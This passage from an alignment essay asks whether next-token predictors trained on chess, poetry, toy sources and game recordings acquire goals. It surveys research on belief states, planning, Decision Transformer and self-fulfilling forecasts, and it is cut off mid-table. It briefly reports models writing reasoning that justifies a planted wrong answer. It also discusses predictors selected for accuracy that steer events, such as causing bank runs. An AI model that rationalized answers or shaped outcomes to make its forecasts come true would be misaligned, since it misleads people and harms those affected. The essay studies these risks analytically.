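The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It applies to recurrent networks and requires training to find the lowest possible loss for a given size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The loss is an average over the source itself, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text would be enough. The distinguisher has limited size and running time, and every opening it receives comes from the source, not from the model's own earlier output.

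The model's size grows only polynomially with k, but its running time can grow exponentially. Suppose the source prints a large number followed by its prime factors, much like the pages in Yudkowsky's objection to the simulator view. A small program can check the factors by testing that they are prime and multiplying them, so a model has to factor the number to be indistinguishable from the source. Nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time, so a practical model would fail on this source however well it was trained.

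Where the theorem applies, it limits how a predictor could act on a goal of its own. If the goal regularly changed the text within k tokens in a way that a small program could recognize, that program would be a distinguisher. But the distinguisher's advantage is averaged over openings from the source, so with ε = 0.1, a model could behave in any way after one opening in ten and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't limit what the model does after openings that the source never produces.

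### The source plus Bayes' rule

The transformer trained on Mess3 has about 140,000 parameters. A lookup table for its window needs 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 rows, fewer than the network has weights. A far shorter description, consisting of the rule for Mess3 (which contains two independent numbers, 90% and 85%) and the formula for updating beliefs, comes very close to the same policy. The trained network departs slightly from this ideal, and specifying its errors exactly would take many more bits.

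This description contains no goal. The rule for Mess3 specifies how the hidden state moves and which letters it emits, and Bayes' rule specifies how to update beliefs about that state after each letter. Neither rule ranks one future as better than another. One could call the network an entropy-regularized agent rewarded with log p, but as with Shannon's generator, the reward would have to contain a description of the source.

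The dispute under Shah's post was over whether pressure towards short descriptions favours compact goals as well as compact beliefs. This network has a compact model of its source, adjusts to new evidence, and gives no sign of a preference. But predicting Mess3 is a tiny task, so the network is not very competent. The experiments on full-sized language models suggest that similar belief states occur in more capable systems, though the evidence so far comes mostly from toy sources.

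### When the source has aims

When a source has aims, as chess players and poets do, the hidden state can include them. In an invented example, a walker in a long corridor is heading for the left or right exit and steps towards it 80% of the time. The hidden state is the exit the walker wants. A predictor starts at even odds and sees the steps right, right, left, right. Each step to the right multiplies the odds for the right exit by 4, and each step to the left divides them by 4, so the odds are now 16 to 1. The predictor gives the right exit a probability of 94% and another step to the right a probability of 76%.

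The update rule is the same as before, but the belief state is now a belief about somebody's aim. A good predictor may need to track the aim before it affects the next step. Two walkers in a maze may follow the same passage and then turn towards different exits. Their next steps in the passage look alike, just as the histories 1, 0 and 0, 1 did, but a predictor that doesn't distinguish them will do worse at the junction. Shai and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model faces a similar problem with its users, since it has to infer from the conversation both which user is writing and what state that user is in.

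The source's description needs to mention the walker's aim only if doing so makes the description shorter. In the corridor, the same matrices describe a person who picks one of two biased coins and keeps flipping it, so "wants the right exit" is no improvement on "steps right 80% of the time". In a large maze, naming the exit replaces thousands of separate probabilities, so the shortest description of the walker very likely contains a goal. The shortest description of the predictor would then contain that goal too, as something the walker might want.

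In the closest experiment so far, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (*Beliefs in feedback*, 2026) trained small transformers on the joint output of simple agents that respond to one another. In the main two-agent experiment, probes recovered a separate belief state for each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Overwriting the belief about one agent also shifted the predictions accordingly.

These "agents" are automata with memory, though, and nobody gave them goals. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two output streams can be written as two such agents in a loop, so being an agent in this sense is as weak a condition as maximizing some utility function, which any policy does. The experiment shows that a predictor can keep separate beliefs about several interacting parts of its source, but it did not test whether those beliefs would include an agent's goals.

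## Imitating chess players and poets, whose behaviour has aims

Unlike the hidden Markov sources above, chess players have a goal, and it is easy to state. In the earlier example, the test for checkmate took about 100 bytes. If demonstrators' goals ever shorten the description of an imitator, they should do so in chess.

Suppose a network has learned to predict the moves of players with a particular rating. One could describe its policy as "try to win, with errors typical of this rating", or as a list of habits, such as recapturing whenever possible, castling early and overlooking bishops on long diagonals. The first description looks much shorter only because it omits which errors these players make, where, and how often, all of which a full description has to specify.

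### Predicting amateurs' moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a family of networks called Maia on games from the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525. They sorted the games into nine bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and trained one network per band on 12 million games. Each network receives the position and the last six moves by each player, and predicts the player's next move. The tests used about 500,000 positions per band and excluded the opening moves and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left.

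For comparison, they tested two engines that play to win. Stockfish searches possible continuations, and limiting its search depth makes it weaker. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero, and copies saved early in its training are weaker than later ones. Both methods are natural ways to program a player that tries to win but isn't very good.

| Program | Best accuracy at predicting human moves | Rating band where it did best |
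|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, a late version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on the 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on the 1500 band | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on the 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |

Even at its shallowest search depth, Stockfish predicted the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones, so weak players' errors aren't simply those of a search that stops early. Each Maia network did best on players close to the rating band it had trained on. Maia was also nearly always better than Leela at predicting blunders.

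A rough calculation shows how much the goal of winning helps to describe players' moves. Suppose that every position has 30 legal moves, and that a description names one favourite and treats the other 29 as equally likely. In the 1900 band, a move then takes 4.91 bits with no description, 3.84 bits if the favourite is Stockfish's move at depth 15, and 3.29 bits if it is Maia's. Playing to win therefore accounts for about two thirds of what Maia saves. If a game has 60 moves, counting both players', 12 million games contain 720 million moves, and the remaining 0.55 bits per move add up to about 50 megabytes. An account of the players' habits that achieved this extra saving would shorten the total description of the training games if it took up less than 50 megabytes itself.

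This suggests that the shortest description of Maia combines the two candidates, with a short statement of the aim and a much longer list of corrections. But the calculation probably overstates how much the aim helps. Stockfish contains rules from human experts as well as the aim of winning, and many of the moves it gets right are obvious ones, such as recaptures, that a list of habits would also cover. There may also be shorter ways to describe the habits. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model how people think about a move, and claims to predict moves 25% better with a different representation.

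The aim in this description belongs to the players. Maia's training rewarded it for matching their moves, whether or not those moves were good. Adding a small tree search, which helps an engine win, made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting their moves. The networks also estimate who will win, but the predicted move comes from a separate output. Like the noughts-and-crosses player that looks up its moves, Maia would keep playing the same way if the rules changed so that the checkmated player won.

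### Short scripts

People also do many things that an observer can predict without knowing what they want. A pedestrian who waits for the green light and then crosses could be going anywhere. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a method called ROTE around this observation:

1. A language model sees a stretch of behaviour and writes many concise Python programs that might have produced it.
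2. Bayes' rule gives each program a weight according to how well it fits what the observer has seen.
3. The programs with the highest weights run from the current situation, and their weighted predictions give the next action.

ROTE was compared with three other methods. The first was behaviour cloning, which trains a network directly on recorded actions, as Maia does. The second infers an agent's beliefs and goals, then predicts the action that would serve those goals. The third simply prompts a language model for the next action.

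In the first test, agents moved around a grid with coloured blocks, each following one of ten hand-written programs, such as patrolling or finding all the green blocks. ROTE predicted their actions more accurately than the three methods it was compared with. Ten people then acted out the same ten behaviours without seeing the code, and ROTE was again the most accurate. It was about as accurate as a group of 25 people who watched 20 steps and predicted the next five. ROTE also made the most accurate predictions in a household simulator, where language models controlled agents doing chores.

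These results are weaker evidence against explaining behaviour by goals than they may seem. The people in the second test were performing scripts, which favours a method that looks for scripts. Human observers still predicted better than ROTE on some tasks, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner, which plainly has a goal. Forcing the programs into a strict script format made predictions worse for the human players and much worse for the chores. Jha and colleagues suggest that inferring goals may work better for the chores.

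A Python program can also contain a goal. Some of the hand-written agents used a path-finding algorithm to reach their blocks, so the shortest program for them would presumably include the target. ROTE searches for concise programs that fit the observed behaviour, so the best one includes a goal only when that makes the program shorter or a better fit. The same test should be applied to imitators. A script without a goal will usually be the shorter description of a pedestrian at a crossing, but it is hard to describe a chess player's moves concisely without including the aim of winning.

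### Outplaying the demonstrators

An imitator can play better than everyone it learned from, which might make it seem to have acquired the goal of winning. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on text transcripts of Lichess games, without giving them the board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

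The results depended on the sampling temperature, τ. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicted, and as τ approaches zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. At τ = 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

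An invented example shows how this works. Ten players face the same position. Each finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake peculiar to that player. A perfect predictor of the group gives the good move a probability of 40% and each of the ten mistakes 6%. Lowering the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | Probability of the good move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
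| 0.25 | 99.5% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor can't beat the best demonstrator at temperature τ = 1 if every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The predictor's distribution is then the average of the demonstrators' distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. A low temperature turns the average into a majority vote, which can beat every demonstrator if they make different mistakes.

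Lowering the temperature does not give the model a goal. The low-temperature model plays whatever most of these players would play, which makes it stronger because the players all want to win and make different mistakes. If 60% of them fell into the same trap, the model would fall into it 60% of the time at τ = 1 and practically every time at τ = 0.001. Describing the stronger policy also takes only a few more bits than describing the original, to specify the value of τ. If the original description contained no goal of the model's own, adding this number does not introduce one.

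The experiments fit this explanation reasonably well. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, Stockfish's estimate of its winning chances was on average about 2 percentage points higher for low-temperature moves than for ordinary samples, but the gain exceeded 5 points in some positions. One would expect this pattern if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders, and Zhang and colleagues describe the whole effect as "just denoising of errors". They think the 1500 model failed to improve because its training games were less varied. In common positions, the moves in its data did vary less than in the other two sets, but three models are too few to show that this was the cause.

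A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls this "skill denoising" and adds two other ways a model can surpass its sources. Skill selection means relying on different experts for different questions, and skill generalization means combining what the experts know to answer questions that none of them could. Neither requires a goal, because both improve the model's knowledge without changing its preferences.

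### A network that imitates a search

The demonstrator can also be a program that searches for winning moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela's policy network that had learned to predict the output of an earlier model's tree search. The network receives a position and gives a probability for each move in a single pass, without external search. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It might do this by recognizing patterns, or it might have learned to look ahead internally.

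Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move, although the knight never goes there. They tested for this in three ways:

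1. They made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network, and then copied Leela's internal activity for a single square from the changed position into the original one. Copying the square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no obvious connection to the first move or the altered piece, even the most influential one only cut it to 37%.
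2. One part of the network seemed to carry information from that square back to the square of the first move. Removing this single connection, out of about 1.5 million, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
3. A simple probe read White's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy.

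This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult tactical positions selected to require it, and only along one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers several lines, although this varied greatly between positions. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network's learned preferences for certain kinds of move override look-ahead in some puzzles.

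Adding search to Maia made it worse at predicting people's chess moves, while a network trained to predict the moves a search would choose learned to look ahead. These results are compatible, because an imitator predicts its demonstrators better when it looks ahead in the same way they did.

Planning, in this sense, is computing what may follow from an action and using the result to choose what to output now. A preference about the world is a tendency to favour some outcome even where the demonstrators would not have pursued it. A chess commentator can plan without having such a preference. The commentator works out that White will give up the knight because mate follows, then does the same for Black, without caring who wins.

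The distinction has little practical effect while Leela is playing a game. The search selected the knight move because it led to checkmate, so the network has to treat checkmate as a reason for the move too, and the shortest description of its policy almost certainly includes winning. A prompt can switch GPT-3 from portraying a smuggler to portraying a customs officer, but Leela has only one demonstrator with one aim, so no prompt can remove that aim. Leela is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that competent policies have goals. Even so, the aim came from the demonstrator. If the training data had come from a search for the quickest way to lose, the same network would presumably have learned to look ahead and play for that. Its training also gave it no reason to favour anything outside the game, such as being allowed to play another one.

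### Planning a rhyme

A poet writing a rhyming couplet often thinks of the last word before writing the line that leads to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examined whether Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar. In the paper's example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ends the second with "rabbit".

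The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into "features", which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the candidate endings "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Three interventions tested whether these features affected the writing:

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words in the middle of the line to ones that led up to "habit".
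- In a random sample of 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. One poem about moonlight, whose second line had ended in "night", now ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit".
- The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions in the text.

The model represents a possible ending for the line early, chooses the intervening words to lead to it, and adapts them when the ending changes. By the definition used so far, this is goal-directed behaviour on a very small scale.

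Prediction alone could produce the same behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poet who wrote the first line would end the second with "rabbit" 60% of the time and "habit" 40% of the time. Partway through the line, the next word is "like" with probability 50% if the poet is heading for "rabbit", but only 10% if the poet is heading for "habit". The correct probability for "like" is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

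A predictor must estimate how the line will end before it can compute this. Once "like" appears, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.30/0.34, or 88%. Setting the probability of "rabbit" to zero lowers the probability of "like" to 10% and changes the middle of the line, much as in the experiment.

On this reading, the "plan" is part of a belief state, an estimate of what the poet intends. That would explain why features for two endings were active at once, just as the chatbot playing 20 questions seemed not to have settled on an object. The experiment can't rule out that the model was choosing between two plans of its own, since either process could produce the same couplets. But the researchers easily substituted "green" for "rabbit", with no sign that the model had any attachment to "rabbit", and there is no evidence that it tries to produce rhymes when nobody has asked for a poem.

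### Preparing for later tokens

Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so its habits may not come from prediction alone. Base models give cleaner evidence. As the discussion of GPT-3 mentioned, ordinary training encourages a network to compute things at one position that are useful at later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much of this is deliberate preparation. They distinguish two possibilities:

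- In pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help with the current token because it will help later.
- With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the current token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

To tell them apart, they trained "myopic" models. Normally, training uses the error at a later position to adjust the computations at earlier positions that fed into it. Myopic training blocks those adjustments, so the network never learns to do work at one position to help a later one. If an ordinary model predicts much better than a myopic one, it must be relying on pre-caching.

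Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each step the network receives a random number x. It usually has to return x, but occasionally it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, which is hard to compute all at once. When the sum was required in 30% of steps, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network computed each sine in advance. It did so even when the sum was required in only 1% of steps and it never used most of the sines.

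English gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch:

| Model | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Using earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 nats, and a myopic model, trained without regard to how its computation at each token affects later predictions, kept all but 0.12 nats of that gain. Most of the apparent preparation in a small model is therefore breadcrumbs, meaning features computed for the current prediction that also help later ones. Pre-caching, which is computing features specifically for later predictions, mattered more in larger models. In tests on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, it was no longer negligible in the largest.

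Later work also suggests that much apparent planning has a simpler explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead from the current state of Google's Gemma 2. If pre-caching explained this ability, the map should rely most on features that developed because they help at later positions. It relied more on features that help predict the next token, which the paper calls strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

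How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its training data. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar computed information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths computed information about much later ones. This makes sense for a predictor, because the first step of a path depends on where the path has to end.

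*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" caused the model to write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changed the output. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering models towards a chosen word brought out more planning, and this planning increased with model size.

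*What's the plan?* (2026) compares implicit planning across several language models and describes circuits like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also cites experiments in which researchers nudge a model towards a wrong answer and the model then writes reasoning that supports that answer. The model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

Planning of this kind therefore seems to be real but inconsistent, and it occurs where it improves predictions. None of these experiments tested for a preference about the world, which would have to show up differently, for example in poems that steer readers towards an outcome the imitated poet wouldn't have wanted.

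### Predictors that need not think like people

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues against expecting a model that imitates people this closely to work the way people do, aims included. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. His example of a product of two primes, mentioned earlier, shows that this task can take more ability than the people who wrote the text had. Even ordinary writing is harder to predict than to produce, because the predictor has to work out from the text what each author was thinking, which the author already knew.

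Yudkowsky concludes that a network might predict human text well without thinking like a human, just as people can predict how a flint will chip without being anything like a flint. He classes GPTs as predictors, not imitators or simulators.

Replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* dispute different steps of its argument. Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that text contains enough information to recover the thoughts behind it. Missing information may well limit how accurate predictions can become, but a good predictor would still have to extract whatever information there is. Another critic accepted that prediction doesn't stop at human ability but denied that it must be harder than being human, because the problems people face are open-ended too. The same critic noted that the post establishes what the training task is and then draws a conclusion about the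 trained network, which doesn't follow. Another reply defends the simulator view by separating two meanings of "GPT", one of which the term "simulator" still fits.

The objection about the training task seems to me the most important, and it applies to goals as well. A demanding prediction task doesn't show whether a network has a goal. Yudkowsky's argument does support separating the demonstrators' aims from the machinery that predicts their behaviour. To predict players of every rating, a network may need to find moves that most of them would miss and judge which players would miss them. This takes more chess knowledge than many of the players have, but it doesn't require wanting either side to win.

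If a network can predict people without thinking as they do, human-sounding text is weak evidence about how it will behave in situations its training data doesn't cover.

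## Predictors whose outputs return as inputs: Decision Transformer and Predict-O-Matic

Maia's predictions had no effect on the chess games it learned from, and the same is true of any model trained on finished recordings. But once a predictor acts, or people read its forecasts and respond, its outputs affect what it sees next. This feedback can introduce a goal even if the original predictor had none.

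### A goal in the prompt

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned a sequence predictor into a game player without training it to win. They started with recordings of play, each a series of states, actions and rewards. Before every state they inserted the return-to-go, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come in that recording. A recording then reads

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

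and a transformer learns to predict each action from what comes before it. Playing a new game takes three steps:

1. The user types in a desired return, and the game supplies the starting state.
2. The model predicts an action, and the game carries it out.
3. The program subtracts the reward just received from the desired return, adds the new number and the new state to the sequence, and goes back to step 2.

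In the paper's simplest example, the recordings come from random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from a goal node. None of the walkers was trying to get anywhere. But when Chen and colleagues asked for the highest possible return, the model produced shortest paths. The reason is Bayes' rule:

p(a | s, R) ∝ p(a | s) × p(R | s, a).

Suppose 100 recorded walks pass through a junction, where 50 turn right and 50 turn left. Exactly ten steps later, 18 of the walks that turned right reach the goal, but only 2 of those that turned left do. Given a return of −10, the probability of a right turn is 18/20, or 90%.

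In a harder test, a player had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 random games and 94.6% after 10,000, while an ordinary imitator trained on the same games stayed below 2%. An imitator trained only on the successful games did about as well as Decision Transformer. In this task, then, asking for a high return amounts to copying the random players who happened to succeed. On Atari games, where recordings were scarcer, copying only the best ones usually worked much worse than training on all of them and asking for a high score.

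On every task, the returns Decision Transformer achieved were highly correlated with the returns requested, so requesting a low return produces poor play. The weights encode no preference for high or low returns. In the graph example, the unprompted model's policy is "walk at random", which contains no goal. With a high return in the prompt, the shortest description of its policy becomes "take the shortest path to the goal node". The people who chose the rewards and typed the number supply the goal, and the number takes only a few bits to specify.

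The resulting player isn't fully goal-directed in the sense used so far. It learned which moves lead where from old recordings, so it would presumably walk into a newly blocked corridor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names the method's central limitation as difficulty with trajectory stitching, which means joining the good first half of one recording to the good second half of another. A model that relies on whole recordings with a high return can miss such combinations.

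### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A more basic fault affects ordinary imitators as well. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

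The model is a perfect predictor. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. But if the model chooses the box itself and samples box 1, it treats this choice as it would the expert's. Its probability that the prize is in box 1 rises from 1/2 to 1, although the true chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

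The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, and the model's choice did not. Let θ be the hidden fact, a an action and o what happens next. After an expert's action, the correct update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

After the model's own action, the middle factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks the action a as an intervention. A system can learn from the effects of its own actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

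The error compounds over a longer rollout. Take the earlier walker in a corridor, who steps towards one of two exits 80% of the time, and suppose now that the walker does this because only that exit is unlocked. A model of such walkers samples its own steps without knowing which exit it is:

| Steps the model has sampled | Probability it gives to "the right exit is unlocked" | Correct probability |
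|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Right | 80% | 50% |
| Right, right | 94% | 50% |
| Right, right, right | 98% | 50% |

Half the time, the model will walk confidently to a locked door. Such problems arise when the demonstrators were responding to facts that the model can't see. The model's update on its own steps would do no harm if the hidden variable were only the walker's intention. After sampling three steps to the right, the model is portraying a walker who wants the right exit, and nothing outside the rollout can contradict that. Characters in GPT-3's stories presumably develop stable aims in this way.

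Typing in a high return can cause a similar mistake, as Ortega and colleagues note in a remark on goal-conditioned planning. A high return in the recordings is evidence that circumstances were favourable, and the model makes the same inference when a user requests a high return, even though the request is not evidence of this.

Language models have the same problem with facts. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and outputs a likely name, which then becomes part of the text it predicts from. People usually know what they are writing about, so the model treats the name as good evidence and generates text defending it.

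### Training a model on its own attempts

More recordings of the same experts would not help, because even a perfect predictor of experts makes this mistake. Ortega and colleagues propose computing the training error from what the expert would have done in the model's place, but this requires an expert who can see the hidden facts. Douglas and colleagues show that training on recordings of the model's own attempts can also work.

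The researchers tested this on a padlock with 15 switches, ten of which had the same correct setting in every game while the other five varied. The demonstrators knew the whole code and always opened the lock on the first try. A small transformer trained on their games learned to predict success after its own guesses too. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, and a measure of the gap between predicted and actual success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened the lock about as often as before, 17.1% of the time compared with 16.3%.

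Douglas and colleagues describe a second fault, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, using a card game. A player picks a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Someone who plays at random wins 1/4 of the games that start with a diamond and 1/2 of those that start with a heart.

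A model of random players who won will therefore start with a diamond only 1/3 of the time. This is an accurate prediction but poor play, because the model itself would always follow a first diamond with two more. It usually avoids the best opening because most random players who started with a diamond didn't go on to play the other two.

Suppose the model now plays many games, keeps the ones it won, trains on those, and repeats. The formula in the paper gives these results:

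| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of training on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| After four rounds | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The odds of a diamond double every round. Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy in any game with a fixed number of steps and a win-or-lose result at the end, as long as the starting policy gives every action some chance.

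In the padlock experiment, the model improved because the failures stayed in the data and taught it what its actions lead to. In the card game, each round discards the losses, so the aim of winning comes from how the data is selected. After enough rounds, the policy is "always play diamonds", or "win" for short, and the model no longer needs to be prompted for a win.

An experiment with noughts and crosses shows signs of this shift from prompt to weights. Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer on all 255,168 possible games, prompted it to win against a random opponent, and trained it twice more on the games it played. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

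| | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to win, moving first | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Prompted to win, moving second | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| No prompt, moving first | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| No prompt, moving second | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The unprompted model improved a lot when it moved first, because its most recent training data came from a player that was trying to win. It didn't improve when it moved second, a position missing from the additional games. The measure of incoherence did not fall consistently, though the theory predicts a consistent fall only in the limit. The reinforcement learning that turns base models into assistants also favours some of a model's own outputs over others, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that part of its benefit comes from removing these two faults.

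### Acting on forecasts against an opponent

The goal can also go in a separate rule that picks the best action given the forecast, leaving the predictor unchanged. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, asked when this is safe against an opponent who wants the predictor to fail. They measure safety by regret, which is how much more the player would have earned per round by choosing the same action every time, whichever was best in hindsight. Regret is low if it shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

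If the data come from the source that the model has learned, choosing the best action for each forecast gives an expected regret of zero or less. The same strategy can fail badly against an opponent. If the model always gives the bit 1 a probability of 1/3, the player will always guess 0, and an opponent who plays only 1s will make every guess wrong. Any player who responds to forecasts without randomizing can be exploited in some game, because the opponent can work out each action in advance.

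Randomizing slightly isn't enough by itself, since the model above would still lose to a row of 1s. But it does work when combined with a forecast based on the frequencies seen so far, such as

(1 + number of times the token has appeared) / (number of possible tokens + number of rounds so far).

Mohri and colleagues use this to repair any predictor. The repaired model follows the original until the original's regret is suspiciously high, then switches permanently to using the frequencies. On data from the original source, this switch almost never happens, so the distribution over whole sequences barely changes. With two actions and 1,024 rounds, one setting of the method keeps the change below 0.2%.

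The repaired model needs a longer memory than the original. Mohri and colleagues prove that for some models that see only the last half of the game, no model with the same limit can both stay close to the original and have low regret, because two sources can look the same over a short stretch yet require opposite predictions.

They also trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits in which 1s became more common halfway through. The repaired version had low regret on all eight sources they tried and did as well as the original on the training source. Its next-bit probabilities differed from the original's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.016 between two copies of the original with different random seeds.

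The goal in this arrangement is a payoff table and a rule for responding to forecasts. Both are short and separate from the predictor. But the basic repair brings the payoffs into the model, because it has to compute regret to decide when to switch. Two models can therefore be almost identical on ordinary data even though only one contains a reference to somebody's payoffs.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

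An opponent makes forecasts fail on purpose, but the public can respond to a forecast in a way that makes it come true. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because somebody made it, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that becomes less likely for the same reason. In an example from *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026), the Federal Reserve predicts a recession, firms build fewer factories, and a recession becomes more likely. Levmore adds that it is often hard to know in advance whether the self-fulfilling or the self-refuting effect will be stronger.

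Automated predictors already have such effects. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the lawyers Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on credit scores. A person with a bad score pays more to borrow, which makes insolvency more likely.

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine built to predict everything, and whether making it more accurate would also lead it to shape the events it predicts. To see how that could happen, suppose the machine publishes the probability of a run on a bank. With invented numbers, if the published figure is below 10%, depositors ignore it and a run happens 2% of the time. If it is 10% or more, depositors become frightened and a run happens 70% of the time.

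Two forecasts are then exactly right once published, 2% and 70%. Their expected log losses are

0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.14 bits

0.70 × 0.51 + 0.30 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits.

Both are perfectly calibrated, but the outcome is easier to predict in the first case. If a company tries two versions of the machine at many such banks and keeps the one with the lower prediction loss, it will keep the one that predicts 2%.

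Here, selection happens to favour the future most people would want. But suppose frightened depositors bring the bank down 99.9% of the time. Announcing a 99.9% chance of collapse then has an expected loss of only 0.01 bits, and the same company keeps the version that causes bank runs. Selection for accuracy favours predictable futures, whether good or bad.

Sometimes no published forecast can be right. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that predicts Bob's actions with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the prediction. When he sees it, he tries to do the opposite, taking an action if the forecast gives it a probability below 50% and not taking it otherwise. Every forecast then has a log loss of at least 1 bit, and the best the machine can do is forecast 50%.

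### Which training set-ups reward influence

Let g(q) be the probability of the event once the machine has published the forecast q. The expected log loss is

L(q) = −g(q) log q − [1 − g(q)] log(1 − q).

Differentiating, with natural logarithms and a smooth g, gives two terms:

dL/dq = [q − g(q)] / [q(1 − q)] + g′(q) log[(1 − q)/q].

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the event. Ordinary training uses only the first, because it compares the forecast with recorded outcomes, which it treats as fixed.

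| Training set-up | Can a forecast change the outcome it is scored on? | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed corpus, collected beforehand | No | Matching the source |
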